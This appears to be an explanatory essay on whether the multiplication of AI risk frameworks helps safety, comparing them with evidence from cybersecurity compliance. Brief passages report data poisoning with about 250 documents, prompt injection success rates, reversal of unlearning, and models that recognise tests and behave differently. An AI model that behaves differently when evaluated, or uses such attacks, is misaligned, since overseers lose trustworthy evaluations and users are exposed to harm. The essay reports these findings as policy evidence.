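# Does the proliferation of AI risk frameworks help or hinder safety?

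## What AI risk frameworks are and how many there now are

An AI risk framework is a published set of steps, controls or commitments for managing a class of risk from artificial intelligence. Government agencies, standards bodies, industry groups and the companies that build AI models all write them. Most are voluntary, though a growing number are legally binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the one best known in the United States in January 2023, and many others have followed.

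People who work on AI policy call this growth proliferation, and they disagree about whether it makes AI safer. Some argue that because nobody yet knows which methods work, trying several at once gives a better chance of finding out. Others worry that every new framework takes up staff time that could have gone into safety work, and that a company with many to choose from can pick the easiest to meet. Both groups could be right about different frameworks.

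### How frameworks, standards, laws, audits and certificates connect

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for risk, works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, tests for those harms, and acts on the results, but there is no pass mark. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable permits for AI systems, objects that an organisation can complete the whole exercise and still not know whether a given system may run. Aviation regulators, by contrast, issue airworthiness certificates. The paper describes the framework accurately, but NIST left out a pass mark on purpose, so that the framework would suit many kinds of organisation and stay useful as the technology changes.

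A standard is tighter, because it is a specification that a recognised body or a group of firms has agreed and that someone can check conformity against. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should run its management of AI, with 38 controls under nine objectives. An auditor compares what the organisation does with what the standard requires, and if the organisation passes, an accredited body issues a certificate. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It covers the organisation's processes and doesn't assess any particular model, so a certified company could still release a dangerous one.

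Unlike all of these, laws are enforceable, but they often rely on voluntary documents. Colorado's original AI statute, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which a defendant can escape liability even if the accusation is true. In California, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so it made reporting compulsory. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces the findings from the state's frontier AI law as part of a dataset of compliance rules.

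*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional order as a chain that starts with public debate and runs through principles, regulation and standards to assurance and, where relevant, certification. The European Union has codified a version of this for products, in which the law sets the requirement and standards show how to meet it. California partly reversed the order, moving from company practice to statute. This matters when assessing the number of frameworks, because a voluntary framework that looks superfluous now may later become the basis for a law.

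### Four families

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are general frameworks for managing AI risk. They cover any organisation that builds or uses AI and almost any harm, from unfair decisions to leaks of private data. They also grow through additions. In July 2024, for example, NIST added a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions.

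AI security frameworks are narrower and deal with people who attack AI systems or turn them against their owners. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in particular kinds of software, including applications that use language models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI, which follows the layout of MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Organisations can conform to the ETSI standard, while the OWASP lists and ATLAS are closer to reference works.

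Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, reviewed evidence that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to certain prompts. They also found that prompt injection, in which attackers slip hostile instructions into a model's input, still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries.

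The third family consists of frontier safety frameworks. In these, developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, publish how they will test their strongest models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. The usual examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They generally rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

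Some frameworks are laws, the most extensive of which is the EU's AI Act. It sorts AI systems by intended purpose, banning some uses and placing heavy requirements on others it considers high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. Its timetable has changed more than its content. Obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay those for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

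### What the counts count

The largest figure in circulation comes from the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to Dhiman, the observatory has counted well over a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives. But an initiative can be a national strategy that engineers don't have to follow, and the overwhelming majority are non-binding.

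Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes, has recorded more than 600 AI regulation and enforcement developments since January 2021, according to Global Trade Alert. That figure is now out of date. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that the repository follows more than 60 jurisdictions. Its monthly summaries list bills, consultations and enforcement proceedings as well as finished rules, so the total is much larger than the number of laws in force. For agreements between governments, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, points to a list of about 40 multilateral initiatives, given as examples rather than a full count.

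Frontier safety frameworks are few by comparison. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change these documents, also covers 12, but includes only developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

*Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit published jointly by the non-profit Partnership on AI and Microsoft, arranges the instruments of AI governance in a "stack" of layers. Abstract instruments, such as multilateral declarations, are at the top, legislation is in the middle, and detailed industry standards are at the bottom. The stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to fifteen in 2025.

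A layer is a type of instrument, so a near-doubling of layers does not mean that the number of rules nearly doubled. Fifty new statutes would add no layers if legislation already had one, while a single new type of document could add one. Where one layer ends and another begins is also a judgement by the people who drew the stack. The growth is decent evidence that AI governance has become more specialised, but little evidence of the burden on any one company.

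New versions also complicate the count. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as new, and by September 2026 version 3.0 was out. According to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, that month Italy also issued a decree on liability under the AI Act, and 20 governments and the EU adopted a call for control of frontier models. A tally of events would record the Chinese revision as one more development, but a company in China would have the same number of frameworks as before and would need to review the updated one.

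Proliferation could help or hinder safety when more frameworks come to apply to the same organisations or the same risks, which none of these totals quite measures. Dhiman names three frameworks as central to the day-to-day work of a firm that operates across borders: the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Such a firm also faces sector rules and customers' demands, so the number that applies to it is more than three but far below a thousand.

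Growth has also been uneven. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country can therefore have many AI policies but few ways to check whether anyone follows them. Public information can miss work that governments don't publicise, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

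### Variety, duplication and conflict

Much of the disagreement about proliferation comes from using one word for three different situations.

Variety means using different methods for the same goal, as frontier safety frameworks do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that many of them describe similar approaches, such as deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but differ in how often developers run their tests and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. If one developer's margin turns out to be too thin, the others can learn from it.

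It is hard to learn from the variety among frameworks when the differences have little justification and the results are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, adds that results are hard to compare between laboratories.

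Frameworks duplicate each other when they require the same thing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's law requires large developers to publish one. A developer that falls under both has to satisfy two authorities about what is, in substance, one policy. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary scheme of the G7 group of large economies, Microsoft noted "significant overlap in core expectations" across the frameworks it had dealt with, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

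Companies create some of the duplication themselves. Dhiman describes companies where the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers adopt the NIST framework and the lawyers read the AI Act on their own. Each group then keeps its own inventory of AI systems and register of risks. This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts rather than measurement, but it suggests that some of the duplicated work would disappear if the three groups talked to each other, even if regulations stayed the same.

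Demands conflict when an organisation cannot meet them all at once. For example, one authority might require a developer to keep every user's conversations for two years so that investigators can trace misuse, while another requires it to delete the same conversations after thirty days to protect privacy. The developer would have to break one rule, leave one market or run separate systems.

Many apparent conflicts are milder than this. Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. The AI Act classifies the system as high-risk because credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses. Under the NIST framework, the bank would assess the likelihood and severity of harm in its own setting and might conclude that the risk is modest. The bank can still comply with both by doing what the stricter one requires. Rules that differ in strictness conflict only if the looser one forbids what the stricter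 one requires.

Conflict between frameworks needs a change in the rules, while variety may need only someone to compare results. The usual remedy for duplication is a crosswalk, a table that shows which requirements in one framework match those in another. Tanner and colleagues report a suggestion that mapping a national framework to NIST's, to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the G7's code of conduct would show firms that complying with one largely satisfies the others. Dhiman is more sceptical, and with reason. The AI Act governs particular systems while ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management, so a crosswalk can match two requirements that call for different evidence. A certificate for the bank's management system does not prove that its credit model is accurate. If a crosswalk implied that it did, checking the model's accuracy would look redundant and someone would skip it.

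None of the tallies above shows how many frameworks add variety, how many duplicate each other, and how many conflict. This is the main reason a count alone cannot show whether there are too many.

### Whether the number is itself a problem

The clearest recent statement of the dispute comes from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of policy dialogues, which met in April 2026 to discuss *Decoding AI Governance*. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the summary by Tanner and colleagues in July. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous.

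Participants broadly agreed that the proliferation of instruments was not in itself the problem. They attributed it to the speed and scale of AI's development, and saw some fragmentation as a natural result of working toward shared norms. One speaker distinguished real divergence from differences that appear when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. Participants also thought the divergence was mostly in language and infrastructure, and less in underlying goals.

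Some of them nonetheless argued that reconciling overlapping obligations takes effort that could go into improving the underlying practices, and that this burden falls hardest on smaller organisations and on public bodies that adopt AI. The obvious answer is harmonization, which means making requirements consistent by merging them, mapping them to each other or accepting compliance with one as proof of compliance with another. The summary also includes a warning, not attributed to any speaker, that harmonization can drift toward the weakest requirements, so jurisdictions should have room to set stricter ones.

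The agreement should carry some weight, but the meeting was not neutral. Three of the people who wrote it up had already argued for expanding distributed governance over consolidating it, in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). A large AI company co-published the toolkit discussed at the meeting. The summary also contains judgements but no measurements, so it cannot show how much effort goes into reconciling frameworks or how often a harmonized rule ends up weaker.

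Support for having many bodies also comes from outside the forum. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) points out that the internet became global without a single authority over it. One organisation developed the technical standards, regional registries coordinated the addresses, and common protocols let the parts work together. This is a good precedent for dividing up the work, but a weaker one for the situation many companies describe, in which several bodies all want a version of the same risk assessment.

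On the other side, ITU warns that without coordination, divergent national strategies could produce incompatible rules that raise compliance costs and weaken governance. The higher costs are easy to believe, but the claim about weaker governance needs more support, because a company with two strict regulators might well be safer than one with a single lax regulator.

### Four possible effects, and the comparison with cybersecurity

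Four effects could determine whether having more frameworks helps or hinders safety. Extra frameworks can take time away from safety work, since the people who fill in a second risk register are often the people who would otherwise be testing the system. They can speed up learning if their methods differ and someone compares the results. They can also change how strict the rules are, because a company may pick the certifier or rule-maker whose terms suit it best, known as forum shopping, but an ambitious body can also set a higher standard. Finally, there can be lock-in, where an adopted standard persists because switching is hard, even if a better one exists. Lock-in is mostly a danger of having too few frameworks or settling on one too early.

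Hardly any of this can be measured yet for AI. Bengio and colleagues judged in late 2025 that most government frameworks for general-purpose AI were too new to show whether they would achieve their aims. Cybersecurity is the natural comparison because it has had overlapping rules, audits and certificates for much longer, and governments have tried to harmonize them. The two fields also have closely related standards. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and Dhiman notes that security teams may treat the newer standard as an extension of the older.

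AI differs from cybersecurity in several ways that weaken the comparison. An auditor can usually establish whether a company encrypts its laptops. It is harder to establish whether a language model will behave well next month, because the same model can respond differently to the same input and its behaviour depends on its training data and the people who use it. Security specialists can also learn from frequent break-ins, but nobody wants to learn by experience about the worst outcomes that frontier safety frameworks address, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Finally, security rules apply to thousands of organisations, including hospitals, shops and town councils, while only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, and most of them have far more money for compliance than a town council has.

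Cybersecurity and AI also differ in who benefits from safeguards. A firm that secures its own network gets much of the protection itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that a frontier developer's safeguards do less good if its competitors lack comparable ones, since an attacker can use another company's model. Evidence from cybersecurity about forms, audits and staff time should therefore apply to AI fairly well, but evidence about which controls prevent harm, or how far a company can protect the public by tightening its own rules, applies much less.

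## When following a framework reduces harm and when it produces only paperwork

A framework can reduce harm only if several steps succeed. Someone must write a requirement, and an organisation must respond with a control, meaning a safeguard such as a second login step or a filter on a model's answers. The control must then work against real attackers and accidents often enough to reduce incidents. If one step fails, an organisation can comply fully with the framework and be no safer, and a second framework will help only if it repairs the step that failed. Nearly all the evidence on where these failures happen comes from cybersecurity.

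### Flaws in the requirements

Sometimes the requirement itself is wrong. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) went line by line through three US security standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They found 148 problems that could still arise if an organisation did exactly what each document required and nothing more. Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of these, a sample that favoured the most serious. They confirmed 36 from what they had seen in practice, called 10 plausible and rejected 3.

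The tax standard alone had 81 problems across 309 controls. It lets technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has tampered with it. Agencies must review their access policies after any "significant change", but the standard never defines the term, so a reviewer can decide that no change counts. Staff must also replace their passwords at set intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down, so complying with this rule may make an agency less secure. The payment card standard covers only the part of a network that holds card data, so a shop with no security anywhere else could pass.

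All four experts had seen auditors use such documents as checklists, so it seems fair to read a standard this literally, even though NIST has insisted that nobody should use them that way. A stronger objection is that the researchers looked only for flaws. They counted hazards rather than break-ins, so their results can't show whether the standards do more good than harm.

Some of the flaws did no damage because organisations did more than the standard required. In New York City's government, a board reviews every request to install software and an automatic system raises an alert when a new device joins the network, though the tax standard requires neither. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) describes other organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compulsory programmes. Some of the security at a compliant organisation therefore comes from work its staff would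 have done without the standard.

A second standard from different authors might close a gap the first left open, but it will have its own flaws that somebody has to fix. Stevens, Dykstra and their colleagues found no clear process for reporting a flaw in any of the three standards. At the time of publication, their 148 findings had led to one change, in the payment card standard.

### Controls that exist only on paper

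Even a well-written requirement does nothing if nobody carries it out. Researchers who study organisations call it symbolic adoption when a firm takes up a practice to look legitimate but keeps it separate from its daily work. In substantive adoption, the practice becomes part of how people do their jobs.

Adoption can also become symbolic between audits. Stevens and colleagues say that many organisations tidy up before an audit and then neglect security until the next one. Their example is the retailer Target, which auditors certified under the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. One case doesn't prove much, since even a diligent firm can have a breach, but it does show that a recent certificate doesn't guarantee security.

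Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme, provides more systematic evidence. It covers five groups of technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester examines a sample of the organisation's systems. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the 53 surveyed organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five groups of controls.

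The percentage is rough because it comes from a small group's reports about itself. It still matters for AI because ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same structure as the security standard. If a company can hold the security certificate without basic protections, one could also hold the AI certificate without basic tests of its models.

An extra framework could also do some good here. Cyber Essentials specifies technical controls that a management standard largely leaves to the organisation, so a firm that adds it may find real security gaps. However, the scheme's own checks may not find them reliably. Cooper (2023) concluded in *Mind the security gap* that neither level of the scheme could serve as an independent measure of assurance.

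### Controls that are in place but work badly

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that compared organisations' security measures with the incidents they suffered. Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system an outsider can reach, consistently ranked as the most effective measure, and applying security patches quickly came next. Both are ongoing tasks that a firm can do well or badly, so they are hard to capture in a yes-or-no question on a form.

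Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, can be less effective than expected. One study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link with fewer insurance claims. Organisations that used it were 1.44 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 5.58 times for those that hardened their systems by removing or locking down what they didn't need.

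Woods and Seymour offer several explanations. Firms may roll the control out unevenly, and an attacker needs only one account without it. Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers than the average email user does. The result may also be partly spurious, because Marsh tested each control separately and did not adjust for other differences between the firms.

They conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, so rules requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The claim about implementation is well supported, but the claim about rules goes too far. One of the studies they review, a survey of Israeli firms, found that six easy controls together were associated with a fall in the share of firms suffering attacks from 80% to 42%. The firms reported their own attacks and controls, so the true effect may be smaller, but the survey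 is still some evidence that a basic checklist can be worth having.

They are more convincing on how rules can waste effort. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known software vulnerabilities, so if a rule required administrators to patch everything within a fixed number of days, most of the effort would go to the other 95%. US agencies have instead paid for shared catalogues of vulnerabilities, including one of those that attackers have used, which administrators can patch first.

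Woods and Seymour are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the 18 studies. This is less worrying because the measures they rank highest are mostly routine work that nobody can sell as a product.

### What happened in hospitals

US hospitals are useful to study because they must disclose breaches and there are detailed records of the security technology they buy. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

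To explain this, they used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years. In the first group, the risk for hospitals with more security technology kept climbing, while in the second it rose until 2006 and then stayed roughly level. The researchers classified the first group as symbolic adopters and the second as substantive adopters. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller hospital chains.

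This study doesn't show that box-ticking makes security worse, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. The model formed the groups from breach histories, so we would expect one group to have a worse history, and "symbolic" is the researchers' interpretation of what that group's members have in common. Six of the seven traits they tested support that interpretation by predicting membership in the direction they expected, while being a teaching hospital predicted the opposite. But the data would look much the same if small, old hospitals simply had too few security staff.

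The surprising overall result may have other causes. Hospitals might buy technology because they have had a breach, although the results barely changed when the researchers varied the order of events in their model. Better tools may also uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. The study cites an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten, so a well-equipped hospital could look worse because it finds more.

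Security investment also seems to help more when a hospital chooses to make it. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* summarises Johnson's research with Juhee Kwon, published in full in 2014, on 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. The benefit of investing early was weaker when outside pressure prompted the investment. Managers who buy what a regulator lists may pay less attention to the threats their own hospital faces. But hospitals that invest without prompting are probably better run in other ways, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of good management from the effect of investing by choice.

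### Careful firms also certify more

Selection bias affects almost every study of compliance. Organisations that choose to follow a framework already differ from those that don't, so a difference in their results may have nothing to do with the framework.

The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials are the best-known example. Pye Tait Consulting repeats an official 2023 figure that organisations with the certificate make 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. A year later the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, put the difference at 92%, using data from the company that provides the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK government presented this as proof that the scheme works.

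Certificate holders can make fewer claims than other firms even if the certificate does nothing. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate has no effect. If 95% of certificate holders are careful but only 30% of other firms are, the holders will make claims at a rate of 1.45% and the others at 7.3%. The holders' rate is 80% lower only because more of them are careful.

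Certificate holders are unusual. Just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible UK organisations held one in early 2024, The Record reported, which is fewer than 1%. In the survey by Pye Tait Consulting, holders rated their worry about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate, though some of that worry may be a result of the scheme rather than a reason for joining it. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. Pye Tait suspects some overconfidence, but if they are even partly right, only part of the controls' effect can be credited to the certificate.

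The evaluation also cites research by Such and colleagues, which found that the scheme's controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour explain how a later paper by the same lead researcher reached a similar figure, 98.5%. The researchers imagined four firms, drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random and worked out on paper whether the controls would fully or partly deal with the 137 that applied. They assumed that the firms installed patches on time, which many firms don't. Real attackers also choose vulnerabilities that suit them, not random ones. The exercise avoids selection bias because no firms chose to join the scheme, but it doesn't test how well the controls protect real firms from real attackers.

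Cyber Essentials probably reduces insurance claims, because its controls include prompt updates and secure settings, which Woods and Seymour found to matter most. The size of the effect is unknown.

The best design would offer certification to firms chosen at random and compare them with the rest, but none of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed did this. The next best is to match each organisation that certifies with one that looked equally likely to do so but didn't, and then check whether the gap between them changes after certification. This approach, which economists call difference-in-differences, accounts for any fixed difference between the two, even one that nobody measured. It fails if the organisations that certified were already improving faster than their matches.

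In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) applied this design to US hospitals that attested to meeting government standards for electronic health records, including protection of patients' data. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link with attestation.

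This study deals with selection bias better than the others here, and its results are much less dramatic than 80% or 92%. It found that certification helped with some kinds of harm but not others, and that part of the benefit took time to appear. A regulator who checked after one year and counted only accidental breaches would have concluded that the programme was making things worse.

### The evidence on AI

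For AI, researchers have mostly studied whether companies keep their commitments. From 2023 onwards, 16 companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

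A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, but the company may still have secure systems. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences from potential thieves. But outsiders then can't tell whether it quietly kept its promise or forgot about it, which makes symbolic adoption easiest.

Developers also seem to act on worrying test results. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models after internal tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. All three reported adding stronger safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update. Frontier safety frameworks call for this sequence. The companies might have done the same without a written framework, but the episode is still better evidence than a published promise.

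The same update, however, says it is often uncertain how well such safeguards work. Models change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards in realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them, and attackers keep changing their methods. Some safeguards can also be removed after release. Developers have tried "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, but where the weights are public, other people have reversed it by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had applied the safeguard, even though it might no longer protect anyone a week later.

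The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes problems with the tests on which frameworks depend. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, get different results depending on their members, their instructions and the number of attempts they make. If they find nothing, the risk may still be high. Developers must then decide how much remaining risk to accept, and there is no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

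Frontier AI frameworks are in a worse position than those in cybersecurity, where an auditor can at least establish that a control is there. With a frontier model, both the safeguard and the measurement that triggers it are in doubt.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers are adopting defence-in-depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. A framework can help by requiring safeguards that a developer would otherwise leave out. A second framework adds only paperwork if it requires the same filter on a model's answers as the first.

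### What data would settle the question

Woods and Seymour credit laws that forced organisations to disclose breaches with creating the data behind many academic studies of cybersecurity. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of incidents and near misses in a common format. It would need to include how heavily people used each model, since a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one, and which safeguards were running at the time of each incident. Someone other than the developer would have to check the record. Developers without a framework would also have to report, so that researchers could compare them with developers that have one.

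Even perfect records would not be enough to show whether frameworks prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose that each of 12 developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 55%, or about 74% if frameworks halve each developer's risk. Five quiet years would therefore be very weak evidence that the frameworks had worked.

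Researchers will have to use earlier signs instead, such as how long a skilled attacker takes to get past a safeguard, how often monitoring catches real attempts at misuse, and how quickly a developer fixes a weakness after learning of it. These signs are imperfect because a developer can improve whatever researchers measure and neglect the rest, but they are more closely related to harm than the number of published policies is.

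General frameworks would be easier to study than frontier ones, since they apply to thousands of organisations and address common harms, such as leaks of private data or wrongly refused loans. A government could, for instance, pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification for a random half of the small firms that apply, then compare complaints and incidents in the two groups over the next few years.

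## How overlapping requirements use up time and attention

An extra framework takes time to follow even if it adds no protection. The time required depends on how much it overlaps with the others and on whether an organisation does the shared work once or several times.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an organisation must follow n frameworks, and each takes c hours a year on its own. If separate teams handle them, the total is nc hours. Now suppose that a share s of each additional framework repeats work the organisation has already done for the first. If someone maps the frameworks to each other so that staff do the shared work only once, the first still costs c hours, but each of the others costs c(1 − s). The total becomes

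c[1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)] + m

where m is the time it takes to make the map and keep it up to date.

If an organization complies separately with five frameworks that take 100 hours each and overlap by 80%, the work takes 500 hours. If it first maps the shared requirements so that it can reuse work, the first framework takes 100 hours and the other four take 20 each, for a total of 180 hours plus the time spent on mapping. Mapping therefore saves time if it takes less than 320 hours. In general, the limit is c(n − 1)s hours, where c is the hours per framework, n is the number of frameworks and s is the share of work that overlaps. For two 100-hour frameworks that overlap by 20%, the limit is only 20 hours, and reading both documents carefully could take longer than that.

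Small firms gain less than large ones from making their own crosswalk, because they have to read the same documents. If a small firm needs only 20 hours per framework, the most it can save in the five-framework example is 64 hours. It would do better to use a crosswalk someone else has made. A regulator could spend 1,000 hours on a good crosswalk and still save time overall if twenty such firms used it.

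The formula assumes that work done once has to be proved only once, but often each authority wants its own form or audit. Suppose that 40 of the 100 hours go on proof, and that no authority accepts another's assessment. Mapping then shortens only the other 60 hours, and the total is 308 hours instead of 180, plus m. Mutual recognition of assessments would save the extra 128 hours. The formula also leaves out conflicts between frameworks, which remain even when a map reveals them.

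### The compliance budget

The formula counts every hour the same, but people's willingness to follow rules can run out before their working hours do. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort and delay against the benefits to themselves and the company. The paper proposes that each person has a limited amount of effort to give to security rules, and that compliance falls once the rules have used it up.

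If this is right, an extra rule can make people follow the existing ones less carefully. An engineer who has already described the same model for three reviews may rush the fourth, even if only the fourth covers a new danger. People will probably neglect the rules that annoy them most or that nobody checks, and those may not be the least useful.

Seventeen interviews can make the idea plausible but can't show where the limit lies. The researchers were studying ordinary employees, for whom security interrupts other work, whereas following rules is a compliance officer's job. The idea therefore applies best to the engineers and managers whom compliance officers keep asking for evidence.

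### What US auditors counted

The fullest official count of overlapping rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private organisations, from 37 agencies. Eighty of them require organisations to send the government at least one of three kinds of report: 48 require incident reports, 52 require security plans or other technical information, and 25 require the results of reviews, audits or assessments.

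GAO calls these requirements only "potentially" duplicative. It sorted the regulations by the type of report they require, but did not compare the contents of the reports or work out which firms have to file more than one. With only three broad types and dozens of regulations in each, almost any rule that requires a report will share its type with another. The figure of 80 is therefore close to a count of regulations that require some kind of report. GAO's online summary says that the 80 "had the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation", which readers could easily mistake for 80 duplicates.

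Up to seven regulations require transport organisations to submit security plans or similar documents, but they mostly cover different kinds of transport, such as airlines and pipelines. In finance, 15 regulations from eight agencies require incident reports, but credit unions and commodity exchanges fall under different ones. An IT contractor that works for several federal agencies is a clearer case of duplication, because it may have to send each agency similar documents about its security.

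The count could also be too low. GAO searched the federal rulebook for ten words and phrases, such as "cyber" and "information technology security", so it may have missed some regulations. It left out state and foreign rules, and documents that a firm must produce only when a regulator asks. GAO says that sorting the regulations took judgement, and that the results are a starting point and "might not be precisely replicable". The results also don't measure how many hours are wasted on overlapping requirements.

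The evidence on conflicting rules is older but more direct. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) restates a 2020 finding about the security requirements that four federal agencies set for state governments. Between 49% and 79% of the requirements had conflicting parameters, such as the number of failed log-on attempts before a system locks a user out. Just over half of the state officials GAO surveyed said such requirements had led to a great or very great increase in staff time.

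This finding is stronger because GAO compared the details of rules that applied to the same organisations. However, many of these "conflicts" may be differences in strictness. If one agency requires a lockout after three failed attempts and another after five, a state can usually satisfy both by choosing three. The extra work is finding the difference, changing the setting and explaining it to two sets of auditors. The numbers may also be out of date, since the agencies have since carried out 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations.

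### What industry says about the hours

Most of the evidence on staff time comes from the organisations that have to comply. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reports on two panels with 12 industry representatives in total. "A few" of them, which GAO defines as two to four, said that complying with cybersecurity regulations took upwards of 50% of their staff's time. One said that up to seven auditors could ask an organisation in their sector for the same information. A few said that specialists hired to find and stop threats often had to do compliance work instead. But experience varied, with one participant counting as many as 13 regulations and another only one.

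Another panel of seven gave similar accounts in September 2025, and GAO published them in March 2026 in another report titled *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). One participant's sector already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and a planned federal rule would add a second report within 72 hours. An organisation can meet both deadlines, so the requirements duplicate rather than contradict each other, but both reports would fall due while the people preparing them may still be trying to stop the attack. Geller (2026) writes in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that GAO had published similar complaints from representatives of three sectors by late September 2026.

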